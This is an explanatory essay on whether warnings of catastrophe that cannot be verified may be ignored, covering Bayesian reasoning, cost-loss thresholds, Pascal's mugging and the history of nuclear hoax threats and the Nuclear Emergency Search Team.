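# Does being unable to tell a real catastrophic risk from a false alarm justify ignoring it?

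## The argument for ignoring unverifiable warnings, and the reply

An unverifiable warning is a warning of harm that its hearers can neither confirm nor rule out before they have to decide what to do. Examples include an anonymous bomb threat, a radar screen showing incoming missiles, and a virologist's prediction that a new strain of influenza will kill millions. Some such warnings are true, but most have turned out to be false alarms, meaning that the danger never arrived. Some of the false alarms were hoaxes, raised on purpose. People who receive many such warnings may adopt a policy of filtering, which means disregarding every warning of that kind without examining each one. A miss is a real danger that nobody warned of or whose warning nobody heeded, and filtering occasionally causes misses of the second kind.

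Whether it is reasonable to filter out unverifiable warnings depends partly on how strong the warnings are as evidence and partly on how burdensome the precautions are. Meteorologists and physicians have worked out much of how to calculate this, since they have to make decisions based on uncertain signs every day.

### The argument in steps

The case for filtering runs like this:

1. No available test separates the true warnings of this kind from the false ones.
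2. The false ones are many, and heeding them is costly.
3. So a warning of this kind carries no information.
4. So the sensible course is to disregard it.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct for some kinds of warning, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. If nobody can tell two warnings apart, everybody should give both the same probability of being true, but this doesn't determine what that probability is.

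Suppose a certain danger is real on one day in 10,000, and a siren sounds on 90% of those days and on 1% of the others. Over a million days, the siren will sound on 90 of the 100 dangerous days and on about 10,000 safe ones. More than 99% of its alarms will be false, and a listener won't be able to tell them from the real ones. The siren is still very informative, because someone who hears it should raise their estimate of the danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112.

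What matters for information is the likelihood ratio: how much more often people hear the warning when the danger is real than when it is not. For the siren it is 90. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds (the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it isn't):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

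The prior odds are the odds of danger before the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Step 3 amounts to the claim that the likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that the warning is equally likely whether or not there is danger. A crank who phones in a warning every Monday regardless of the danger has a likelihood ratio of 1, so if the odds of danger were 1 to 999 before he called, they are still 1 to 999 afterwards. But we need grounds for thinking that a given warner is like the crank rather than the siren, and a long list of false alarms is not enough.

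### What "ignore" can mean

Even if we grant step 3, step 4 is ambiguous. A person can "disregard" a warning by leaving their estimate of the danger unchanged, by treating the danger as impossible, or by taking no precaution. These usually go together in daily life, so it is easy to argue for one and then act on another.

If a warning is equally common with and without the danger, its likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing it should leave the estimate of the risk unchanged. It doesn't justify lowering a positive estimate to zero, because multiplying the prior odds by 1 leaves them positive. Reaching zero would require a likelihood ratio of zero, which means the warning is never heard when the danger is real, so hearing it would prove that everyone was safe. A person who hears an uninformative warning and concludes that nothing can happen is therefore treating it as proof of safety. Not hearing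 the warning is also uninformative, because its absence is equally common with and without the danger.

Whether to take no precaution depends on the prior probability of a catastrophe and on the precaution's benefits and drawbacks, not just on the likelihood ratio.

### When a small probability is worth acting on

How sure a person needs to be before acting depends greatly on the action. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat a patient for malaria, which kills quickly, even when malaria is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

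The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability of the danger, L the loss if it arrives, C the cost of a precaution and r the share of the loss that the precaution averts. Without the precaution the expected loss (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) is pL. With it, the person pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Acting is the cheaper course when C is less than prL, which means when p is above the action threshold:

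p* = C/(rL)

Suppose a precaution costs 2 and would avert half of a loss of 10,000. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2 divided by 5,000, or 1 in 2,500. A warning with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is worthless because it leaves that probability unchanged. Someone whose prior was 1 in 1,000 should take the precaution after the warning, since it averts an expected loss of 5, but should have been taking it before the warning too. For someone whose prior was 1 in a million, the precaution averts an expected loss of only 0.005 and is a waste of money.

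Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, reached the same result for repeated weather warnings. He assumes the precaution removes the whole loss, so his threshold is C/L. He showed that when a forecasting system has no skill and issues its warnings at random, the user should never take the precaution if the base rate (how often the event has in fact occurred) is below the threshold, and always take it if the base rate is above. In his example, a damaging event happens on one day in thirty and costs an unprotected user 1, while protection costs 0.1 a day. Over thirty days, never protecting costs 1 on average and always protecting costs 3. If protection cost 0.02 a day, always protecting would cost 0.6 and be the better choice, even though the forecasts would still have no skill.

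Stephenson's arithmetic also contains a better argument for filtering than the four-step one. When the base rate is below the threshold, a warning is worth heeding only if its likelihood ratio is large enough to raise the odds above the threshold. That takes a ratio of about 3.2 in his example, and about 400 with a prior of 1 in a million and a threshold of 1 in 2,500. In the second case, a person can reasonably filter out warnings that carry some information if they are confident that the ratio is below 400, without claiming that true and false warnings are indistinguishable. The required ratio rises as events become rarer. Stephenson found that for vanishingly rare events, a warning system lowers expected loss only if it warns much less often than the events occur, a condition that very few people who warn of catastrophe meet.

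But expected loss is an average, and someone who could not survive a very large loss may care more about the largest possible losses than about the average. Stephenson therefore also looked at value-at-risk, the level of loss that a user will exceed only with some small chosen probability. In his example, the average loss was lowest when the system gave a false alarm on 8% of uneventful days, while the value-at-risk was lowest at 23%. A user who mainly fears ruin should therefore accept nearly three times as many false alarms.

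Factors outside the simple formula can also raise the threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when users are intolerant of false alarms, a forecaster does better to set the warning threshold above the cost-loss ratio. Whether false alarms do reduce people's trust is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from tornado warnings.

Judging by tuberculosis treatment, people are not very good at sensing how likely a danger must be before they should act on it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies that compared the probability of disease at which the benefits of treatment begin to outweigh its harms with the probability at which doctors say they would treat. For pulmonary tuberculosis, the calculated threshold was around 2–3%, but most doctors wanted 20–50%. Part of the gap may be defensible, because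 doctors seem to weigh a death from unnecessary treatment more heavily than a death from untreated disease, which is a value judgement rather than a miscalculation. But in a small study from Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold only from 2.8% to 11.9%, while the health workers' intuitive threshold was 52.5%. The feeling that a danger is "too unlikely to bother with" may come more from a dislike of acting in vain than from what is at stake.

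### Looking before deciding

Finding out a little more is a third option, and a smaller commitment than either acting or not acting. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what the doctor does. De Rooij and colleagues give formulas for the range of probabilities in which a test meets this condition, and the formulas also apply to any precaution.

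Suppose an inquiry comes out positive in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 5% of the cases where it isn't, and keep the threshold of 1 in 2,500. Then:

- If the prior is below about 1 in 45,000, even a positive result leaves the danger under the threshold, so there is no point in asking.
- If the prior is above about 1 in 264, even a negative result leaves it over the threshold, so the person should take the precaution straight away.
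- Anywhere between, the inquiry can change the decision.

A prior of 1 in 1,000 is inside that range. Taking the precaution without the inquiry costs 7 on average (2 for the precaution and 5 in remaining expected loss), while taking it only after a positive result costs about 5.6. The inquiry is therefore worth up to 1.4, or 70% of the price of the precaution, but it is worth nothing at the prior of 1 in a million.

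Step 1, "No available test separates the true warnings from the false ones," may be correct if a test has to be conclusive. But the inquiry in the example is useful even though, with a prior of 1 in 1,000, a positive result still leaves the probability of danger below 2%. Someone who filters out unverifiable warnings gives up both the precaution and every crude or partial check, such as calling the number back or looking at a second instrument.

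Waiting can also be a way to learn about a risk. In *Wait and See*, Tan (2026) modelled the owner of an object whose risk of failure changes from stage to stage. At each stage, the owner can pay for prevention or wait. The best policy is to wait until the probability of failure passes a critical level and then pay for prevention. This helps only if the risk can be detected before the failure happens, which may not be possible with the most troubling warnings.

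### Learned helplessness about arguments

Many warnings of catastrophe come as arguments, often long and clever ones, and the hearer has to judge the reasoning. The best-known defence of filtering concerns this situation. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), first posted on an older blog, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalled reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* rewrites the chronology of the ancient world. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals.

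He resolved this by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge whether a claim about ancient history was true by how convincing he found it, and that he should leave the subject to professors of archaeology. By Bayes' rule, he argued, if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence of truth, and one should keep one's prior.

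This argument is much stronger than a complaint about false alarms, because Alexander had in effect tested his own judgement. The mutually exclusive theories gave him evidence about his likelihood ratio. He thought most people would do well to be similarly stubborn about a wider range of subjects, since otherwise any smooth-talking swindler could persuade them of anything. Similarly, one man complained to him both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong, and Alexander thought the second complaint partly explained the doctors' behaviour.

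*On accepting an argument if you have limited computational power*, an essay from an online forum about reasoning, proposes a more selective rule. A reader should accept an argument only if they have found no error in it and would have expected to find one if it existed. A mathematical proof meets this standard because checking each step takes little skill. A loose chain of plausible claims about the future usually doesn't. The essay also argues that situations in which killing one person would save ten are very rare, while mistaken beliefs about being in one are much more common, so most people killed on that reasoning would die for nothing. The calculation about false alarms in the siren example therefore also applies to the hearer's own judgement, and when the remedy is this drastic, it favours filtering warnings before acting on them.

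Asking people who have studied a warning closely doesn't help much either. Philip Trammell has described a selection effect that makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. People who meet an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments, and go on to the next round only if they find the first compelling. That depends partly on how strong the arguments are and partly on random error. Suppose that half the people who hear each round find it compelling by luck alone. Even if the claim is false, about 31 of every 1,000 people who begin will get through five rounds, and all 31 will believe it. They'll also be reassured to find that the sceptics each left over a different step, and that nearly everyone who has studied that step disagrees with the sceptic.

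One good objection is that Alexander's essay uses "ignore" in two senses. His Bayesian remark supports keeping one's prior, but just before it he says he will refuse to "admit even the slightest possibility that you might be right", which is an estimate of zero. The difference is harmless for claims about the Bronze Age, since nothing he does depends on them. It matters a good deal when a prior of 1 in 1,000 would justify a precaution.

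Alexander's rule also rules out fewer warnings than it seems to, because he deferred to experts rather than to a prior of his own. If the experts are the ones giving the warning, he should heed it under the same rule, and if they are divided, the rule is little help. Someone who can't trust convincing arguments also can't rely on them to dismiss a danger. Alexander limited the policy, saying he trusts his own reason in most matters, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also granted that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

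Trammell's effect has similar limits. It occurs with true claims as well as false ones, so it is a reason to discount believers' unanimity but not to think they are mistaken. The people who dropped out are also a selected group, and most of them never heard the later arguments. His account also suggests that we could learn more, at least in principle, by having randomly chosen people hear the whole case and counting how many it persuades.

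### The reply, and where the prior comes from

The reply to the argument for filtering out unverifiable warnings is that being unable to tell a real risk from a false alarm does not justify assuming that a warning is false, or that it is true. People who use this reply to argue for precaution tend to forget the second point.

Not knowing whether a danger is real does not lower the probability of harm, which is still above zero and has to be counted in the expected loss. Being unsure about the probability itself can even strengthen the case for acting. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Their overall probability is the average, about 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold for acting of 1 in 2,500. Almost all of that average comes from the higher figure. The possibility that the chance is only 1 in a million is therefore a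 poor reason to do nothing, unless the person is fairly sure that it is that low.

We are also ignorant about the remedy, because C and r are estimates too. A precaution expected to avert half of the loss may do nothing or make matters worse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it averts half and a 40% chance that it backfires and adds 60% to the loss. On average it then averts only 6%, the threshold rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 300, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 no longer justifies it. A vaccine can have side effects, an evacuation can kill people on the roads, and a retaliatory strike against missiles that don't exist would cause the catastrophe the warning system was meant to prevent. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, a study of early warning for aid agencies, stresses that acting in vain has significant consequences, and asks decision-makers to check that a threshold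 holds up under every plausible set of costs and losses. If C could be anything from 1 to 5 and the precaution could avert anything from a quarter to three quarters of the loss, the threshold lies somewhere between 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 500. A prior of 1 in 100 justifies the precaution anywhere in that range, a prior of 1 in a million never does, and at 1 in 1,000 the answer depends on which estimates are right.

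The reply shows that "nothing will happen" does not follow from "nobody can tell", but it does not by itself justify any precaution. It also needs a limit on L, because a large enough imagined loss would bring any prior over the threshold, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

Most of all, it leaves open where the prior comes from. The conclusion in the worked example depended on whether the prior was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and neither Bayes' rule nor the threshold formula determines which is right. Stephenson takes the base rate as given and constant, which he thinks is a good approximation over a season or less. That is reasonable for frosts, since there are records. For a danger that has never occurred, someone has to pick a reference class, the set of past events to compare it with, and the choice can change the answer by orders of magnitude. Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander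 disagree about AI partly for this reason. A warning can also distort the prior it is supposed to update, because someone who had never thought about the danger before has to estimate the prior after hearing the warning.

Using a range of priors doesn't remove the difficulty, because people still have to judge how likely each prior is to be right. The person torn between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million should take the precaution if they give the higher figure at least a 40% chance of being right, and otherwise should not. For an unprecedented danger, they will have to base that judgment mostly on arguments, which Alexander had learned not to trust.

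## Pascal's mugging: a threat with no evidence behind it

The action threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss in the earlier example were 10 billion instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 1 in 2.5 billion instead of 1 in 2,500. So someone with no evidence for a warning can make it seem worth heeding just by claiming that more is at stake.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth living as a believer. The mugging involves only finite stakes, so it can't be dismissed by saying that infinities are confusing.

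### The threat and the promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

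The stranger's story is very improbable. But Yudkowsky pointed out that if we judge hypotheses by their simplicity, as Occam's razor recommends, a story about 3^^^^3 victims isn't much less probable than the same story about a thousand, because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He worried that an AI that calculated this way would take the threat seriously, while a person would dismiss it. He had no solution, though he said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

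*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story as a dialogue, with a promise instead of a threat and numbers small enough to work with. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with more. Pascal turns down an offer of 20,000 livres. He thinks a stranger has perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise like this, but is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

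The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he has them and will keep his word. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days of life:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over. A lower probability wouldn't have saved him. Once he settled on any probability p, a promise of more than 1/p happy days would be worth more than the wallet. If he had chosen 10⁻³⁰, the mugger would have offered a little over 10³⁰ days.

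### A ceiling on what can be lost

Pascal could deny that value grows without limit. If no outcome can be more than 10¹⁵ times as bad as losing the wallet, then avoiding a threat with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is worth at most a tenth of the wallet, whatever number the mugger names.

Limiting how bad an outcome can be works against the mugger, but such a limit is hard to believe in. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, since another year of a bad life doesn't seem to matter less after many bad ones. The limit also has to be at the right level, because the mugger can still win if it is very high. If it is low enough for ordinary catastrophes to reach, a disaster that kills six billion people is hardly worse than one that kills three billion, which is a poor principle for making decisions about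 catastrophes.

A more modest version limits the number of people who could die rather than how much their lives can matter to us. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that all of them die amounts to less than a millionth of one expected death, which isn't worth five dollars to prevent. To get past this limit, the mugger needs simulated or future victims. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, which uses future victims, a man in a pub argues that Pascal should buy him a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action changes it. Anyone who gives future generations full weight therefore can't rely on the size of the present population to keep the stakes down.

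### A probability that falls as fast as the stakes rise

Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres were sensible, and the economist Robin Hanson proposed a general version of them in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person can decide whether N others live or die, only about one person in N can have that power. So before looking at any evidence, we should put our chance of being that person at about 1 in N. The expected number of lives saved by paying the mugger is then N times 1/N, or one, so he gains nothing by naming a larger number. His story about magic is also improbable, which brings the expected number far below one.

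This "leverage" argument is attractive because it gives a reason for the low probability besides not wanting to pay. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it could also penalise claims that are probable enough to take into account.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) describes a magic coin that always lands heads if the mugger is telling the truth and is fair if he is lying. Each head doubles the odds that he is honest. Starting from 10⁻¹⁶, it would take 54 heads in a row to make his story more likely than not. Starting from 1 in 3^^^^3, nobody could live long enough to see enough heads. Most of us would surely start to wonder whether he was honest well before then, which suggests that our real prior is higher than the leverage argument implies.

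Kaas also noted that we can be unsure whether the leverage argument is right. If we give it a 99% chance of being correct, there is still a 1% chance that the original calculation applies. The expected value of paying therefore falls only by a factor of about 100, and the mugger can make up for that by adding two zeros to the number in the threat.

### Threats that cancel out

For all anyone knows, the stranger will kill his victims only if he *does* get the money. Some of Yudkowsky's readers argued that the two possibilities cancel out, so there is no reason to pay. Yudkowsky thought a similar argument answered Pascal's original wager, because for every god who rewards believers we can imagine another who rewards atheists, and one infinite reward is as large as another.

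With finite stakes, the two probabilities have to be exactly equal to cancel out. If both are about 10⁻¹⁶ and they differ by one part in a million, the difference is 10⁻²², and a threat to 10²⁴ people still leaves a difference of 100 expected deaths. One reader thought the difference would favour the mugger, since people keep their word more often than chance. Another replied that the stranger is either not an ordinary person or has opened with an outrageous lie for profit, so what we know about ordinary people's honesty is not much help.

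The second reader is partly right. The threat is very weak evidence, and it isn't obvious which conclusion it supports. But weak evidence doesn't make the two probabilities exactly equal, and we would have to know both very precisely to be sure that they were.

### Paying as a policy

Someone who pays one mugger is likely to meet others. Another of Yudkowsky's readers objected that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims with large enough numbers, and that other people would find out. A person with $100 who gives $5 to every mugger will also run out of money after 20, and won't be able to help if the 21st has some evidence.

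Paying encourages more muggers, which is a good reason for real people to refuse, but it doesn't fully solve the puzzle. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who reason as he does. Pascal is delighted, because he expects to profit from every mugging. He is right by his own figures, since the loss from encouraging muggers is finite and a large enough promise outweighs it. Kaas also observed that we can always change the story so that strategy doesn't matter, for example by making the encounter secret and the last of its kind.

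The policy argument also applies only to dangers that respond to our behaviour, such as real extortionists, who may try again if they are paid. Building telescopes to look for asteroids doesn't make one more likely to hit the Earth. A policy of preparing for asteroids could at most encourage more people to ask for money to look for them.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The bluntest solution is to treat every probability below a certain level as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have advocated a rule of this sort, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss under the name "Nicolausian discounting". With a cut-off of 1 in a billion, Pascal can ignore the mugger no matter what the mugger promises.

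If we ignore any risk below a cut-off, say 1 in 10,000, then what we ignore depends on how we divide up the risk. A century has about 53 million minutes, so a danger with a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century has only about a 1 in 5 billion chance of happening in any given minute. Someone who applied this rule each minute would never guard against the danger, even though the risk over the century is far above the cut-off. The same happens with more ordinary risks. Suppose that crossing the road without looking carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury. Under this rule, a pedestrian would never need to look, but if he crossed that way once a day for 50 years, he'd have about a 1 in 6 chance of serious injury.

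A natural fix is to apply the cut-off to a whole policy instead of to each occasion, so that the pedestrian considers the risk of a lifetime of not looking. But then we need to decide how many occasions to count together, and if we count enough of them, even the mugger's threat passes the cut-off. If everyone alive met such a mugger every day for a century, and each mugger had an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, there would be about a 3% chance that at least one of them was. A cut-off may be a useful habit for a person with limited time, but it requires a separate judgement about which risks to group together, and whether a risk is ignored can depend on that judgement.

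### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell accepted that we should care about expected value but argued that people calculate it badly. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second rating more, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants aren't perfect. Similarly, we should change our expectations only slightly when we hear a rough estimate.

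To make this precise, Karnofsky assumed that our prior for the value of an action follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the error in the estimate does too. The best corrected value is then the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the estimate be X. If the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well, its weight is 1/X², and the corrected value is:

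(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²)

For large X this is just under 1/X, so a larger claim is worth less. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common approach of trying to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and multiplying the estimate by 0.0001.

| Claimed value X | Value after multiplying by 0.0001 | Karnofsky's corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
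| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The cautious-looking method eventually makes a wild claim look excellent, while Karnofsky's makes it almost worthless. Unlike filtering, his method also lets evidence change our minds. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 has a corrected value of only 0.099. If 100 independent estimates, each with an error of 10, averaged 10, the error would shrink to 1 and the corrected value would rise to 5.

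### Why fat tails bring the mugger back

Karnofsky's result depends heavily on his normal prior (a bell curve), whose thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. Kaas (whose essay was funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation working on risks from AI) calculated that under this prior a value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's point that vaccinations in poor countries appear to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich countries. A normal prior gives anything more than seven standard deviations above the median a chance of only one in hundreds of billions, so it would have nearly ruled out some things that have happened.

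With a fatter tail, whether larger claims count for more depends on whether the probability of a stake of at least X falls faster than X rises. In one of Kaas's examples, the chance that a charity saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. Multiplying each figure by its probability gives 1 and 0.1. The larger claim still counts for less, but only by a factor of ten, and moderately good evidence could reverse the order. If the chances were 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the products would be 100 and 1,000, and the larger claim would count for more even without evidence. Priors based on simplicity, like the one that troubled Yudkowsky, have tails of this second kind.

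Karnofsky knew that the shape of the prior's tail was crucial. He thought that most reasonable priors would fall fast enough, and that any that didn't would have strange consequences, including Pascal's mugging. Kaas replied that we can't choose a probability because we like the decisions it leads to, since it has to come from some model of the world. Kaas seems right. A simpler reason to doubt that the formula settles the mugger's case is that it treats a claim as a noisy measurement. That is reasonable for a charity's cost-effectiveness, but the mugger is either honest or lying. The expected value of paying him is therefore still the probability that he is honest multiplied by what he promises, and it depends on how quickly that probability falls as he promises more. Choosing a normal prior assumes an answer to that question without arguing for it.

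Russell's dialogue considers what happens if Pascal also allows for mistakes in his own tiny probabilities. In one model, his prior for how likely a mugger is to be honest centres on 10⁻¹⁶, and his estimates are often wrong by several orders of magnitude. If he estimates a particular mugger's chance of being honest at 10⁻¹², he should divide that figure by 225. He should then refuse an offer whose expected return seems to be 100 times its cost, but accept one where it seems to be 1,000 times. The discount is larger if his errors are larger, but it is always finite, so some offer will still persuade him.

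The correction also works in the other direction. If a mugger seems so dishonest that Pascal puts his chance of keeping his promise at 10⁻²⁰, that estimate is probably too low, and Pascal should raise it by a factor of about 1,500. Pascal therefore plans to turn down some generous-looking offers from the more trustworthy muggers and accept worse-looking ones from the shadiest. Arnauld admits that this is not completely reassuring.

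### What any general rule costs

Beckstead and Thomas offer a reason why nobody has found a rule without unwelcome consequences. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by 0.1%. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

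Any theory for comparing such tickets must have at least one of three unpleasant features:

- It is *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- It is *timid* if it sometimes lets a person pass up any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a slight fall in its probability.
- It is *non-transitive* if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

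Pascal is reckless when he pays. Treating chances below 1 in a million as zero is timid, because we would accept the devil's first 13,808 swaps and refuse the next, although it would multiply the years by ten and reduce their probability by 0.1%. Bounding utility is also timid. The leverage argument and Karnofsky's adjustment don't avoid the problem, because they are ways of estimating probabilities, which are already given in this story.

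Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity can also make the best action depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect. If there is a limit to how bad things can be, for instance, enough suffering in distant galaxies could bring the total so close to that limit that a new disaster on Earth would hardly count. Recklessness has troubling consequences too, since a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite certainty, which brings back Pascal's original wager. When the stakes are harms, a reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for sufficiently many more years. A timid person may refuse to exchange a vast harm for a much smaller one that is very slightly more likely.

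*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a philosophical blog post responding to this paradox, recommends setting formal decision theory aside when it leads to absurd results, since people managed without it for most of history. That is a reasonable response to the devil's 50,000th ticket, but it is less helpful with a real warning, because someone still has to judge whether the values involved are huge enough to make the theory break down.

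### Which risks are like the mugger's

Most of the risks that people worry about are far more probable than 10⁻¹⁶. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that they will probably never experience, and engineers inspect bridges that would almost certainly have stood for another year anyway. Nobody thinks that these pilots and engineers have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. Reducing a risk of 1 in a million may be a waste of money in a particular case, but only because the cost exceeds the expected benefit, and we can work that out without choosing between recklessness and timidity.

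Asteroids are a good example. Kaas assumed that impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once every 100 million years, which is a one-in-a-million chance per century. If such an impact would kill everyone, spending about $100 million on a search programme that ruled out an imminent one works out to roughly $10,000 per expected life saved. That calculation counts only people already alive, so it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future victims.

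Critics reply that the main problem is the weak evidence behind the probability, not its small size. *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), a blog post endorsing Karnofsky's analysis, argues that a rough subjective guess that a frightening technology will destroy the world should not be treated as equivalent to a well-established probability of an asteroid impact, even if the two numbers are the same. On this view, it may make sense to pay attention to a 1 in a billion risk calculated from good data and ignore a 1 in 1,000 risk that somebody made up. People who call concern about AI a Pascalian wager are often making this kind of objection, not claiming that the probability is minute.

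Pascal's mugging is a fair objection to taking a guess at face value, but we can correct the guess and use the corrected figure. Suppose someone warns of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and we think there's only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the warning rests on anything solid. If we treat the danger as zero if it doesn't, the corrected chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000. That is too low to justify spending 2 to avert half of a loss of 10,000, but high enough if the loss is a million. Karnofsky would warn that discounts picked in this way are often far too small, and the mugging shows how badly they can fail. To justify using 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in a billion, we would need to know something about the people who give such warnings and how often they have been right.

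## Nuclear extortion letters and hoax bomb threats

People who threaten to blow up cities and aircraft have left a long record, unlike Pascal's mugger. Nearly all of them were lying, but officials still have to decide how to respond to each new threat.

### A letter about Boston

In a hoax letter to the FBI in May 1974, an extortionist threatened to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless he got $200,000. William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, assembled a team to search the city, according to *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009), a collection of declassified documents. The search was badly organized. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, two US nuclear counterterrorism officials, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) that the scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and that nobody had brought power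 drills to fit the radiation detectors into the rented vans.

Cameron Reed, in an American Physical Society newsletter, traces nuclear bomb threats back to 1970, when the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a typewritten note on his windscreen about a uranium bomb hidden in the city. A second note included a drawing of the device, which an expert considered roughly accurate. Police identified the writer, a 14-year-old boy, by his handwriting.

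The Boston search appalled President Ford, and in November 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission made its Nevada office responsible for finding stolen nuclear weapons and responding to nuclear bomb threats. The office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), made up of weapons scientists who keep their ordinary jobs and deploy in a crisis.

### Judging a threat from its text

Deploying for every letter would have been very expensive, so in 1977 two government agencies funded a project to assess a threat's credibility from the message itself, according to The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages*. Reed describes three tests: whether the author seems determined to carry out the threat, whether the device is technically feasible, and whether the plan is practical. Two teams work on each threat and check each other's conclusions.

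For the technical test, analysts used a computer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory that held thousands of pages of public writing on nuclear weapons, from newspaper articles to spy novels. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the analysts compared threats with this material to see whether the author understood the subject or was just copying.

The Orlando drawing shows that technical knowledge is only modest evidence of a real bomb. In 1975, someone threatened to blow up New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing by a person who clearly knew some nuclear physics. The FBI left a fake ransom at the agreed place, but nobody collected it or wrote again.

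A claim that officials can check is much better evidence. In 1979, the manager of a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina found a letter and a vial of an unknown substance outside his office. The writer said he had stolen more than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and threatened to send samples to newspapers and activists unless he received $100,000. The plant confirmed that the uranium was missing. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist, and NEST's scientists inferred from the letter that the thief had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. They were right. The authorities arrested an employee, who led them to the cans of uranium in a nearby field. Low-enriched uranium is reactor fuel and can't be used to make a nuclear bomb, but the theft was real, and officials would have missed it if they threw away all nuclear extortion letters.

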